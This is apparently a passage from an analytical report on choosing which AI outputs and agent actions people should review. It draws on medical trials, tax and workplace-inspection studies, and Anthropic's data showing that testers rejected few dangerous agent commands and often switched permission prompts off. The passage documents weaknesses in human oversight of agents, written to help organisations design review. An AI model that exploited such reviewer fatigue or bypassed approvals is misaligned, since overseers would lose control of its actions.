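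Wrong advice clearly did harm. Withholding it prevented the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians still missed more needed treatments than they did without AI. The difference in overall accuracy (55% versus 62%) was not statistically significant, but the rise in missed treatments was. Jabbour and colleagues point out that a missed treatment may do more harm than an unneeded one in these patients. An organisation that looked only at accuracy would therefore overestimate how much the message helped.

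The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness or practice could explain part of the difference from that baseline, but not the difference between the two AI groups. Among clinicians who had used decision-support tools before, the miss rate rose by two points with the message, compared with 13 among the others. Experience with such tools might help, but the experienced clinicians were also older and more often physicians, and the study was too small to separate these explanations.

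A difference in what reviewers saw could explain why the two experiments disagree. In the wildlife study, each image came with one question, so a deferral could only mean that the question was hard. In the hospital study, the message appeared beside scores for other conditions. Clinicians may have taken the missing score to mean that the condition was absent, or paid more attention to the conditions that had scores, although everyone in that group had first confirmed that the message expressed no opinion. A claims screen that shows scores for the amount and the date but none for the account number could have the same effect. The company should therefore measure catch rates using the screen and wording that its reviewers will see.

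### Approving an agent's actions

AI developers have begun to publish figures on how well people check agents. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the reflexive clicking described earlier "approval fatigue". The 97% approval rate doesn't show how many dangerous commands people approve.

To measure how often people reject dangerous commands, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

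Anthropic published these results to support replacing the prompts with that check, so independent confirmation would be valuable. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, which may have made them less careful than real developers. Anthropic also doesn't say whether the vendor chose the moment of the dangerous prompt at random. If not, people who had clicked through 50 prompts may have been less careful from the start. Still, these biases would have to be very large for the true catch rate to be respectable when the measured rate was 13.6%.

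A catch rate that low changes which reviews are worth their cost. Even if reviewers make no false corrections, they have to catch at least 20% of errors in class C and 4% in class D to repay the £4 cost of a review. At 13.6%, a class C review avoids only £2.72 of loss, so the company should release those outputs unreviewed or find a better way to check them. A class D review avoids £13.60 at that rate, but only £5 at the 5% rate seen late in long sessions, which is £1 more than it costs.

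Developers seem to look harder at larger decisions. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval but only 3% of requests for permission to take a single action. The 39% doesn't measure how often they catch dangerous plans, since they may reject a plan just because they want something else, but it does show that the same users don't approve everything. They might therefore review small requests more carefully if many were combined into one plan.

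Frequent prompts can also lead people to switch review off. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands or turned on the mode that bypasses permissions, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in that mode. A rule that escalates too many harmless actions can therefore lead to fewer reviews than a more selective one.

### Tired reviewers

If reviewers get worse as they work, each escalation makes the later ones less useful. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) account for this in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*. Their deferral method, FALCON, decides whether to send a case to a person based on the case and how many cases that person has already handled.

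Their model of a reviewer has a short warm-up followed by a decline. After the warm-up, accuracy after ρ reviews is

*w*(ρ) = *w*_base + (*w*_peak − *w*_base) / (1 + exp[*k*(ρ − ρ₀)]),

where *w*_peak is the best accuracy, *w*_base is the level towards which it falls, ρ₀ is the number of reviews at which half the decline has happened, and *k* sets how sharp the decline is. With one of their example settings and a session of 100 cases, a reviewer starts at 90%, reaches about 100% after five reviews, is down to 85% by the 38th and then approaches 70%.

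FALCON learns by trial and error in simulated sessions. It is rewarded for each correct final answer and penalized if the number of cases it sends to the person falls outside set limits. It can therefore save a reviewer's best work for the cases that need it, while an ordinary method treats the first review and the hundredth alike. Zhang and colleagues report that, on four sets of images, FALCON was generally more accurate than four earlier methods at every share of human work they tried.

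The test favours FALCON because the simulated reviewers tire in the way it learned to predict, while the earlier methods assume no fatigue. The simulated reviewers' accuracy depends only on how many cases they have done, so they are as accurate on hard images as on easy ones. The wildlife experiment suggests that this isn't true of real people. The simulated reviewers also never recover during a session, so the tests can't show how much a break would help. The results support tracking each reviewer's workload, but they don't show how quickly a company's staff will tire.

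In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) uses a simpler model to ask how many actions an agent should send to a person. The simulation covers 125 actions of a coding agent, such as editing a file or deleting a folder. Turan labelled 83 of them as needing approval or blocking, and the simulation counts all 83 as dangerous. The reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first *C* reviews. The catch rate then falls by two percentage points with each further review until it reaches 20%.

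| Reviews before fatigue begins | Escalation rate with the fewest misses | Danger missed at that rate | Danger missed when everything goes to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Missed danger was lowest when the agent escalated 64% to 72% of its actions. When it escalated fewer, more dangerous actions went ahead unseen, and when it escalated more, the tired reviewer approved too many. Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it in real people, so the result follows from the assumption, as Turan says. The percentages also aren't targets for other organisations, because two-thirds of the actions in this set were dangerous, and the best rate would probably be much lower where danger is rarer.

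The result also depends on the order of the reviews. In the simulation, harmless actions can use up the reviewer's attention before a dangerous one arrives. If the reviewer could take the riskiest actions first, adding harmless ones at the end of the list would do no damage. But an agent waiting for permission can't usually wait until the end of the day, so it needs a rule that sends only some of its actions for review. A claims company can sort a day's letters before anyone starts work, and it should start with those where review could prevent the most loss.

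### How the three policies load reviewers

The policies differ in how much work they give reviewers and in how often that work contains an error. The last column of this table covers an ordinary day.

| Policy | Reviews on an ordinary day | If volume doubles | If 100 large payments on clear facts replace routine replies | Reviewed outputs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected-loss rule | 150 | 300 | 250 | 4.7% |
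| Random 15% | 150 | 300 | 150 | 6.9% |
| 15% with the highest error probability | 150 | 300 | 150 | 20% |
| Capacity rule, ranked by expected loss | 150 | 150 | 150 | 4.7% |

Reviewers see fewer errors when outputs are ranked by expected loss than when they are drawn at random, because most of the reviews go to class C, where errors are rare. If people reviewing payments behave like people searching images, they will miss a larger share of the errors under this ranking. The ranking still avoids far more loss than a random draw. But a company that measured its catch rate on class B, where one output in five is wrong, and applied it to class C would probably overestimate how many errors its reviewers catch.

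The expected-loss rule also gives reviewers the most work on the days when the outputs are riskiest. Suppose the volume doubles and the same staff try to do all 300 reviews. They make no false corrections, but they catch only 50% of errors instead of their usual 80%. The reviews cost £1,200 and avoid £7,000 of loss. If the staff instead reviewed only the top 150 and still caught 80% of errors, the reviews would cost £600 and avoid £8,800 of loss, leaving the company £2,400 better off.

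The longer list is better only if the catch rate stays above about 67%. A capacity rule avoids this problem if the company sets capacity at the number of reviews people can do well in a day, which may be far fewer than they can click through. The expected-loss rule gives the same protection if the company includes in the cost of each review the loss from errors that reviewers will later miss because they are more tired. A fixed share offers no such protection because the workload rises with volume regardless of how the reviewers are coping.

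## Trials and field studies of risk-based against uniform checking

The claims example shows what each policy would cost if its figures were right, but not what happens in practice when a risk score determines what people check. The best evidence on that comes from breast screening, medical research and public inspections, where the usual practice was to check every case equally or to pick cases at random.

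### Breast screening in Sweden

Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in European screening programmes. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) compared this practice with using an AI system to choose which mammograms needed a second reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, software randomly assigned 105,934 women in southwest Sweden to one of the two methods.

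In the procedure that Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) describe in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, the AI system gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read images that scored 10, and one read the rest. The radiologists could see the score, and for scores of 8 or more they could also turn on marks around suspicious areas after first looking at the image without them. They were told to recall a woman for further tests if her image was in the riskiest 1%, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

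*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the workload and the cancers found. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the *interval cancers*, those that screening missed and that were found before the next round or within two years.

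| Outcome | AI score decides | Two readers for all |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all known cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The AI-guided rule required 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers (95% interval 9% to 51%), with almost the same number of false alarms. Lång and colleagues didn't time the radiologists, but they assumed a rate of 50 images an hour and estimated that the rule saved 4.6 months of one radiologist's work for the first 80,000 women.

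The trial's main outcome, interval cancers, was 12% lower under the AI-guided rule, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20% in exchange for a lighter workload, so the rule narrowly met their standard. This is good evidence that the rule doesn't leave many more cancers to surface later, but only weak evidence that it leaves fewer.

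The rates imply about 82 interval cancers under the AI-guided rule and 93 under the other, a difference of 11. Screening under the AI-guided rule found 76 more cancers, so most of these would probably not have surfaced within two years. Finding them early may still help, since the increase was mainly in small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. But some might never have caused harm, and the trial can't yet show how many.

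The choice between one and two readers probably doesn't explain the extra cancers, because removing a second reading gives radiologists fewer chances to notice a cancer. Lång and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which two readers found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than one reader. The gain more likely came from the marks, or from closer attention to images with high scores. MASAI introduced all of these together, so it can't separate their effects. In the ScreenTrustCAD trial, an AI system replaced one of the two radiologists, and detection rose by only about 4%. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, which reviews both trials, advises against combining their results into one figure because the trials tested different things.

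The case for dropping most second readings rests on how the cancers were distributed across risk scores. Lång and colleagues reported the results by score for the first 39,996 women under the AI-guided rule.

| AI score | Women | Cancers found | False alarms | Women screened per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | 253 | 5,077 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 151 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 208 | 14 |

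If a second reader finds one extra cancer for every ten already found, as the meta-analysis roughly implies, the programme would need about 140 second readings to find one more cancer among images that scored 10, and about 50,000 among those that scored 1 to 7. Even if this guess is wrong by a factor of five, the second readings should go to the highest-scoring images.

A radiologist read every image in MASAI, so the trial didn't test also dropping the first reader for scores of 1 to 7. That policy would have removed about three-quarters of the first readings, and each cancer found in those images came with about 42 false alarms. But six women with these scores had cancers that the programme might then have missed.

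A fixed cut-off can also produce a different workload from the one planned. The system was calibrated to give each score to about a tenth of images, but 21% scored 1 and only 7.2% scored 10, so the radiologists did fewer second readings than planned. A fixed share of 10% would have added some of the images that scored 9. Radiologists found one cancer for every 140 women with that score.

An expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* says that MASAI covered one country, one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and that its radiologists had moderate to high experience. A programme with less experienced radiologists might lose more accuracy by having only one of them read most images.

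### Checking the records of clinical trials

Sponsors of medical trials send monitors to hospitals to compare trial records with patients' files. This is closer to office work than reading mammograms is. *Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring* (Brosteanu, Schwarz and colleagues, 2017) reports the ADAMON study, which randomly assigned 213 hospital sites in 11 academic trials to one of two monitoring rules.

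Under the extensive rule, monitors checked all the data for every patient and visited sites as often as needed to do so. The risk-adapted rule first classified each trial by how dangerous its treatment was compared with normal care, whether it had other risk factors, and how robust its procedures were. In low-risk trials, monitors visited each site once and checked the key data for at least 20% of the patients recruited so far.

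In intermediate-risk trials, the monitors visited each site after its first one or two patients and judged whether it had noticeable problems. If it did, they generally returned at least three times a year and checked key data for at least half the patients. Otherwise, they generally returned at least once a year and checked key data for at least 20% of patients. They also checked all the data for one patient in the site's random sample, to look for systematic mistakes outside the key data. At the sites they visited, they confirmed that every patient existed and had consented.

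Auditors who didn't know which rule a site had followed then examined 1,618 patients' files. They looked for major violations that remained, such as an ineligible patient or an unreported complication.

| Outcome | Extensive | Risk-adapted |
|---|---|---|
| Sites audited | 76 | 80 |
| Patients audited | 755 | 863 |
| Patients with a major violation | 64.2% | 59.2% |

These raw percentages mix trials of very different difficulty. After adjusting for differences between trials and sites, Brosteanu and colleagues estimated the effect of risk-adapted monitoring at −0.04 on the log-odds scale, which is close to zero, with a 95% interval from −0.40 to 0.33. They had set a limit of 0.60, expecting violations in about 7% of patients. At that rate, the limit allows an increase to 12%, but at a rate of 50% it allows an increase to about 65%, which is far too much. The upper end of the interval is below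 the limit, and the interval rules out an increase of more than about eight percentage points.

The saving was large. Extensive monitoring took 2.7 times as much time on site, and 5.2 times as much in the low-risk trials.

The results may have been similar partly because neither kind of monitoring prevented many violations. Sites didn't make consistently fewer mistakes with later patients, and Brosteanu and colleagues think that simple checking of records could not have prevented or repaired most of the problems, which they partly blame on needlessly complicated trial rules. Monitoring did repair some mistakes, since 69% of the consent problems that monitors found were gone by the time of the audit. But because ADAMON had no sites without monitoring, it can't show how much of the result is due to good targeting and how much to checks that made little difference under either rule. Similarly,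 if a claims company's reviewers catch 10% of errors, halving the number of reviews would change very little.

The main outcome also counts every major violation equally, so a patient whose signature lacked a date counted the same as one whose serious complication went unreported. Of the serious complications that sites failed to report on time, 31% were never reported under risk-adapted monitoring (50 of 162), compared with 18% under extensive monitoring (23 of 128). That is 5.8 unreported complications per 100 audited patients, compared with 3.0. The comparison does not adjust for clustering by site, so a few poor sites could account for the difference. The difference is still worrying, because an unreported complication could put other patients at risk, and the headline result does not show it.

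ADAMON excluded high-risk trials because risk-adapted monitoring of them would have been almost as thorough as extensive monitoring. Its result therefore applies to reduced monitoring in low- and moderate-risk trials.

A French trial, OPTIMON, had a similar design. According to its registration, reproduced in Veeva's *Optimisation of Monitoring for Clinical Research Studies*, it planned for 1,800 patients and compared the pharmaceutical industry's usual practice with monitoring based on the patient's level of risk. It aimed to show that the lighter strategy was no worse at producing accurate data and meeting regulatory requirements. Like ADAMON, it covered only low-risk and intermediate-risk studies. Its results were not yet available when Brosteanu and colleagues published theirs. Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence, later examined eight studies of monitoring strategies and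 found no evidence that risk-based monitoring was inferior to extensive visits, though this does not establish that the two are equally good.

Neither design tests whether the risk assessment picks out the right sites. Brosteanu and colleagues describe another study that does, called TEMPER. It paired each site that central staff had flagged as a problem with an unflagged site of similar size, sent monitors to both, and compared what they found. A company could test its own ranking the same way, by pairing some of its escalated outputs with similar unescalated ones and reviewing both.

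### Workplace inspections in the United States

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has far less capacity relative to its task than a screening programme. According to Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024), it oversees about 8 million American workplaces and can visit less than 1% of them, even with help from state agencies. It therefore has to choose which ones to visit.

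Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, studied an OSHA programme that had allocated some inspections at random, which allows a fair comparison between inspected workplaces and similar ones that inspectors didn't visit. On average, an inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a reduction of 9%.

Johnson and colleagues then used machine learning to estimate how many injuries OSHA would have averted by inspecting different workplaces. Giving priority to workplaces where an inspection would prevent the most injuries could have averted up to twice as many as OSHA's actual inspections did. Giving priority to those with the most expected injuries could have averted nearly as many as the first approach.

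The two rankings correspond to ranking outputs by expected loss and by the loss that review avoids. Johnson and colleagues' estimates suggest that OSHA would have lost little by choosing the simpler ranking. This is somewhat reassuring for a company that can't yet estimate catch rates for each kind of output, although inspectors and reviewers may differ in where they are most effective.

OSHA didn't try either ranking, so these are estimates of what it could have done. In their online appendix, Johnson and colleagues consider whether the reported injury rates are accurate and whether results from the random inspections apply to other workplaces. Both questions would matter more if OSHA adopted the rule. Employers who knew that a high injury rate led to an inspection would have a reason to report fewer injuries, which would make the data used for the ranking less accurate.

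### Tax audits in the United States

A tax authority audits returns to recover unpaid tax and to estimate how much tax goes unpaid overall. The first purpose favours auditing the returns with the highest expected yield, and the second favours a random sample. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022) reports a collaboration with the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) that used several years of anonymised audit records to study whether one selection method can serve both purposes.

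A company faces the same problem when it adds a random floor to the expected-loss rule. The floor is a separate sample with its own budget, whereas the IRS study used one algorithm both to recover revenue and to estimate unpaid tax. The algorithm selected audits in batches and learned from each batch. It recovered an amount comparable to that of methods designed only to raise revenue, and its estimate of unpaid tax was unbiased but less precise.

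The estimates are less precise because each underpayment found among rarely audited returns represents many others. The IRS method lets the agency choose how much precision to give up for more revenue.

Methods that put more weight on revenue also audited fewer returns that needed no change. This helps honest taxpayers on the whole, because an audit takes up their time even when it finds nothing. But this result is an average, so it doesn't show whether the burden shifted from one group of taxpayers to another.

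Ranking by yield can easily cause such a shift. Suppose wage earners' returns have a 30% chance of an $800 error and small firms' returns have a 10% chance of a $50,000 error. Ranking by probability assigns every audit to wage earners, while ranking by expected yield ($240 against $5,000) assigns every audit to firms. If auditing a wage earner costs $50 and auditing a firm costs $5,000, ranking by yield per dollar spent assigns every audit to wage earners again. Each rule can seem sensible, so the authority should compare each group's audit rate, and the share of its audits that find nothing, before and after changing the rule. A company that escalates customers' claims has the same reason to check who waits longest for a decision.

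The IRS was incorporating results from this and related research into its audit selection when the paper appeared. The comparison used past audits, so it can't show how taxpayers would respond if they worked out which returns the new method tends to select.

### What the designs compare

The studies differ in what their rules took into account and in whether both sides had the same amount of checking.

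| Study | What the rule used | Equal amount of checking? | Basis of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | Probability | No, 44% fewer readings | Randomised trial |
| ADAMON | Probability and stakes, as separate criteria | No, less than half the time on site | Randomised trial |
| OPTIMON | Mainly stakes | No | Randomised trial |
| Workplace inspections | Expected injuries, or expected injuries averted | Yes | Estimates from random inspections |
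| Tax audits | Expected revenue | Yes | Simulation on past audits |

MASAI's score estimated how likely a woman was to have cancer, and the rule treated every missed cancer as equally bad. ADAMON's rule considered both how likely mistakes were and how much they would matter, but it used categories instead of multiplying the two. Only the inspection and tax studies ranked cases by something like expected loss. None of them compared that ranking with a ranking by probability alone, so they don't show how much multiplying by the size of the loss adds in practice.

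MASAI and ADAMON are similar to comparing a review of everything, which costs £4,000 a day in the claims example, with a review of only classes C and D, which costs £1,220. They show that people can do much less checking without a clear loss on the main outcome. The inspection and tax studies are closer to comparing a random 15% with the 15% that has the highest expected loss. They suggest that the same amount of checking can prevent more harm, or recover more money, if it goes to the right cases. This second comparison matters more to a company whose review team is already too small, but the evidence for it is weaker because nobody had put the new rules into practice.

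MASAI is most relevant to deciding when to add a second reviewer. For example, the claims company might have one person read every large payment and a second read only the disputed ones. MASAI gives weaker support for releasing outputs that nobody has read, which the eye-disease study explored only on past images. MASAI's risk score also had a firmer basis than most, because the developers trained the AI system on more than 200,000 examinations with over 10,000 marked cancers, and biopsies showed which of the recalled women had cancer. A language model's stated confidence in its own answer is a much poorer guide, as the tests on language-model outputs found.

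The work of ADAMON's monitors was more like that of claims reviewers, but they found problems in about 60% of the patients they checked, whereas class C errors occur in 2% of outputs, and people may overlook errors that rare. The thoroughness of checking in ADAMON was also set for whole sites, so the trial provides little evidence about picking single outputs from a day's work. It would be more relevant to a company deciding how closely to check each office or each type of letter.

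An inspection can make a workplace safer for years, while correcting one AI output fixes only that output unless the company also changes the system. The 2.4 injuries averted therefore have no equivalent in a single review. Ranking cases by the harm a check would prevent is still useful for AI outputs, as is checking some at random to learn that ranking. The tax study is the closest match in structure because it also involves many separate documents, losses in money and a need to know the overall error rate. But taxpayers have a motive to hide their errors, which an AI system filling in claims letters usually lacks.

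An organisation could fill the main gap by running a trial. The claims company could toss a coin each morning to decide whether the day's 150 reviews go to a random sample or to the top of the expected-loss ranking. With perfect reviewers, it should find about one £1,000 error on a random day and seven on a ranked day, or roughly 10 and 70 over ten days of each. Because the coin makes the two sets of days alike on average, the company could compare the value of the corrections, less any damage from wrong corrections, without checking the outputs it released unreviewed.

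## Justifying a risk-based policy to an organisation

Before the claims company can run that trial, it needs agreement from people with different concerns. Managers want to know what the new rule will cost and how many staff it needs. An auditor wants to recompute the rule's decisions from the records and check whether staff followed them. A regulator cares about the people harmed by errors and about whether the law requires a person to make the decision.

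### The business case

With perfect reviewers, the company's total cost is £7,077 a day if it picks 150 outputs for review at random, and £1,220 a day if it picks them by expected loss. Both policies use the same staff for the same hours, at the same cost of £600. Picking by expected loss therefore saves £5,857 a day, or about £1.46 million over 250 working days.

The £1.46 million yearly saving assumes that reviewers make no mistakes, so it is not a realistic figure to present to the board. If reviewers catch 80% of errors and introduce errors into 1% of the correct outputs, the saving falls to about £870,000. If they introduce errors into 2%, it falls to about £570,000. A proposal that is still worthwhile at £570,000 is more convincing than one that depends on saving £1.46 million.

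The finance director may also ask where the saving will appear. The company loses money when the system overpays a claimant, but when it underpays a claimant who never notices, the claimant bears the loss and it doesn't appear in the company's accounts. The business case should therefore give separate figures for the company's own losses and its customers' losses. Otherwise the finance director will expect to see the full £870,000 in next year's accounts.

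For staffing decisions, managers need a curve of total cost against reviews per day. The table gives points on three such curves.

| Reviews a day | Random, perfect reviewers | By expected loss, perfect reviewers | By expected loss, 80% caught and 1% spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | £7,620 | £7,620 | £7,620 |
| 50 | £7,439 | £2,820 | £4,270 |
| 100 | £7,258 | £2,020 | £4,160 |
| 150 | £7,077 | £1,220 | £4,050 |
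| 200 | £6,896 | £1,320 | £4,174 |
| 400 | £6,172 | £1,720 | £4,670 |
| 1,000 | £4,000 | £4,000 | £7,033 |

Suppose the company has five reviewers, who each do 30 reviews a day. The operations manager wants three and the head of risk wants eight. Cutting to three saves £240 a day and leaves another 60 class C outputs unread. With perfect reviewers, the cut adds £1,200 of expected loss, so the company loses £960 a day overall. With the less accurate reviewers, it adds £372, and the company loses £132 a day overall. The two managers are therefore arguing about how well the reviewers work, which they can measure by planting errors in the outputs.

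Going up to eight reviewers adds £360 a day and avoids at most £180 of loss, so on an ordinary day the head of risk is wrong too. The head of risk may reply that the extra people are for busy days, and the company can draw a second curve for those. If the operations manager still wants the cut, somebody would have to sign off on accepting £1,200 a day of extra expected loss to save £240, assuming perfect reviewers.

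### From a cost table to a live rule

The justification starts with a table of error costs, signed by the people responsible for each loss. Lonkar recommends that business, control and risk owners define the losses together, considering how easily someone could detect or reverse an error and how likely anyone is to act on the output. At the claims company, the head of payments would sign off on the cost of a wrong payment, the head of complaints on the cost of a bad letter, and the data protection officer on the cost of a privacy breach. The manager of the review team would sign off only on the cost of review. An owner who won't name a figure can sign a statement that the cost is above the break-even point.

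The company then *back-tests* the rule by applying it to past decisions. This requires outputs whose right answers are known, which the old policy may have supplied. If reviewers have read a random 15% for 20 days, the company has a representative sample of 3,000 checked outputs. On average, 450 of them belong to classes C and D and contain 21 errors that would cost £21,000 in total. The other 2,550 contain 186 errors that would cost £1,860. The expected-loss rule would have picked the 450 and, with perfect reviewers, avoided 92% of the loss. A company that had reviewed only low-confidence outputs couldn't run this test.

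Even a back-test of 3,000 outputs may not fully show which classes are worth reviewing. It would include about 300 outputs from class C, with about six errors among them, which is compatible with a true error rate from 0.7% to 4.3%. With perfect reviewers, class C is worth reviewing if its error rate is above 0.4%, so the whole range supports reviewing it. With reviewers who catch 80% of errors and spoil 1% of correct outputs, the break-even rate is 1.7%. That falls inside the range, so the back-test can't show whether class C belongs in the queue.

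The back-test should use the scores the software would have given on the day, not scores from a model that has since learned from those outputs. Lonkar advises choosing the threshold on one set of documents and testing it once on another, keeping all documents from one customer or template in the same set. If no threshold meets the error limits, the system isn't ready to release outputs without review. Lonkar would not let the company relax the threshold after seeing the test errors.

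The next step is *silent running*, also called shadow mode, in which the new rule produces its list every day but the old rule still decides what people read. This can reveal problems that can't be found in old records, such as scores that arrive after the letters have gone out, or a storm that would fill the queue for a week. In Lonkar's sequence, people then verify the critical parts of each output. After that, the company releases a few low-risk types automatically, and it widens the scope only after independent tests.

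Silent running can be expensive. Each day the new rule flags 150 outputs, and the random sample includes about 22 of them. The company releases the rest, with an expected loss of about £5,950. If the estimates are right, 20 days of silent running cost about £117,000 more than switching at once. They also leave records of payments that the company flagged as risky and sent anyway, which would look very bad if one of those payments turned out to be wrong. The company could reduce both problems by sending class D to reviewers from the first day and running only the rest of the rule silently. Twenty days should be enough to test the software and the workload, but not to learn much about errors that happen once a month.

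The random floor of 50 checks a day starts when the rule goes live. Managers may want to cut these checks, which mostly find £10 errors, but the next step depends on the checks.

Senior managers should then set a limit on the average daily loss they accept from unreviewed outputs. Under the rule, that loss averages £620 a day, so they might set the limit at £1,000. The company would have to average the loss over about 20 days, and the estimate from the floor would then normally fall between £480 and £760 a day. Applying the limit to each day separately would cause too many false alarms. Each error found among the 50 daily checks represents 17 errors, so finding six implies a loss of £1,020, and chance alone would produce six or more on about one day in six.

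If the floor's checks found one £1,000 error, the 20-day estimate would rise by £850 a day, which would usually be enough by itself to exceed the limit. This is reasonable because the rule assumes that the unreviewed classes contain no such errors.

Finally, the company should decide before launch what would trigger a return to wider review and who can order one. Lonkar recommends naming the owners, alert thresholds and response times in advance. The claims company's list might look like this.

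| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| The 20-day estimate for unreviewed outputs is above £1,000 a day | Stop automatic release of the class responsible until someone finds the cause |
| The floor finds a £1,000 error in class A or B | Check every output for misfiled payments that week |
| The model, prompt, scoring software or cost table changes | Repeat the back-test and a short silent run |
| The score is missing or the software times out | Send the output to a person |

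The staff must be able to carry out these responses. Reading all 1,000 outputs would take 34 reviewers, and the company has five. Checking only whether each output belongs in its class is much quicker, and the company can hold letters back until it fixes a fault. As Lonkar suggests, it should also keep the last combination of model and policy that passed its tests, ready to be restored quickly.

### Records of outputs that nobody reviewed

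A reviewer who approves or changes an output leaves a record. For an unreviewed output, the company has only what its software saved at the time, and if the model has since changed, nobody can reproduce the score. The following record for a class B letter adapts Lonkar's list of what a system should preserve.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Output, source documents and time | The letter and the claim form, with a digital fingerprint that reveals later changes |
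| Versions | Model, prompt, scoring software, cost table |
| Error probability | 20% |
| Error cost | £10 |
| Expected loss | £2 |
| Cut-off that day | £4 |
| Hard gates | Checked, none applied |
| Random floor | 1 in 17 chance, not drawn |
| Reason for release | Expected loss below the cut-off |

An auditor can take 50 such records, multiply the probabilities by the costs, compare the results with the cut-off and confirm that the costs match the signed table. This takes only a little longer than auditing a random draw, and it shows whether the company followed its rule. To test whether the 20% was accurate, the auditor also needs the results of the random floor.

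The recorded reason for release should distinguish outputs that weren't worth reviewing from those that staff had no time to review. On the day of doubled volume, a team that can do 150 reviews releases 150 class C outputs without review, each with an expected loss of £20. If one of them harms a claimant, the claimant's lawyer will want the record of why it was released, because it shows that the company thought a review was worthwhile and didn't do it. Managers may prefer not to keep such records, but the records are also the best evidence that the company needs more reviewers.

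These records contain personal data, so Lonkar recommends encrypting them, restricting access and limiting how long the company keeps them. The limit should still leave enough time for people to file complaints and legal claims.

### Objections to the policy

Eventually an unreviewed output will do serious harm, and people will call the decision not to review it negligent. This can happen under any policy that leaves some outputs unreviewed. Reviewing a random 15% of outputs misses about six of the seven large-payment errors each day and uses 85% of the reviews on letters where a mistake costs £10. The company would find that hard to explain to a claimant who had lost £1,000.

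The standard in negligence law is generally reasonable care, and one well-known test for it closely resembles the expected-loss rule. In United States v. Carroll Towing (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose, Judge Learned Hand reasoned that failing to take a precaution is negligent if its burden is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the gravity of that harm. Courts seldom do the arithmetic, and English courts weigh similar factors without a formula. A written calculation can also hurt a company if it looks as though managers priced an injury and decided to accept it. The company's position is much better if its cost table counts the whole harm to customers instead of the compensation it expects to pay.

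An organisation can often explain a risk-based policy in one sentence, which answers another objection, that everyone understands "we check 10%" but nobody understands a score. The claims company, for example, checks every large payment and a random sample of everything else. Other organisations can write a similar rule by grouping their outputs into a few classes, although this makes the ranking slightly worse. "We check 10%" is also less informative than it sounds, since a customer with a large claim may assume that the 10% includes it.

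Staff may understate the cost of errors to shorten their queue. If someone lowered the estimated cost of a class C error from £1,000 to £150, the expected loss would fall to £3 and the queue would shrink by 100 outputs a day. The company would lose an extra £1,600 a day. Departments that don't pay for reviews have the opposite incentive. If the head of complaints raised the estimated cost of a bad letter from £10 to £25, reviewers would get another 250 letters a day.

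One remedy is to charge each department for the reviews it causes as well as the losses it suffers. Another is to have somebody outside both groups question the figures, which the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), written for US banks, calls "effective challenge". The challengers need expertise, independence and enough standing to get things changed. The company should also compare the table each year with the actual cost of errors, and log who changed each figure and why.

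Finally, similar customers may receive different treatment. This also happens with a random share, but everyone then has the same chance of review. A risk-based rule gives people different chances, so the company needs a good reason for the difference. The size of a payment is usually a good reason, but a customer's language is not, even though it affected which requests went to a person in the tests by Yao and colleagues. The company should compare how often review delays each group's letters and how many of each group's unreviewed letters are wrong, using the random floor for the second figure.

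Setting the cost of an error by the size of the payment can also be unfair in itself. A £60 underpayment may do more harm to someone who then can't pay the rent than a £1,000 underpayment does to a large business. If the cost table records only the amounts, the rule protects the customers with the largest claims. The company can correct this by basing the cost on the harm to the person. A small change may be enough, because Class B letters go to reviewers once an error costs more than £20.

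### Where a fixed share is easier to defend

Reviewing a random share of outputs is better for a new system with no record of errors, because the company can't yet tell which outputs are risky and the random reviews provide data for a later back-test. A random share is also easier to defend when the company is measuring the error rate for an outside body, because the result doesn't depend on the company's own risk scores.

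Small organisations may not save enough to pay for the work that a risk-based rule requires. A firm with the same mix but only ten outputs a day would save about £59 a day with perfect reviewers, or less than £15,000 a year. That wouldn't pay for someone to maintain the cost table, the scores and the tests. Such a firm could read every large payment and sample the rest, which needs no model.

Random selection also suits checks on staff expenses, because nobody can accuse a manager of favouritism in choosing whom to check. If a contract specifies a percentage to review, the company has to meet it but can add risk-based reviews.

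### Rules that allow proportionate review

The EU's AI Act places duties on "high-risk" systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services among the fields concerned. The official text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires human oversight to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The article sets no general percentage of outputs for people to read, but the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its outputs and stop it.

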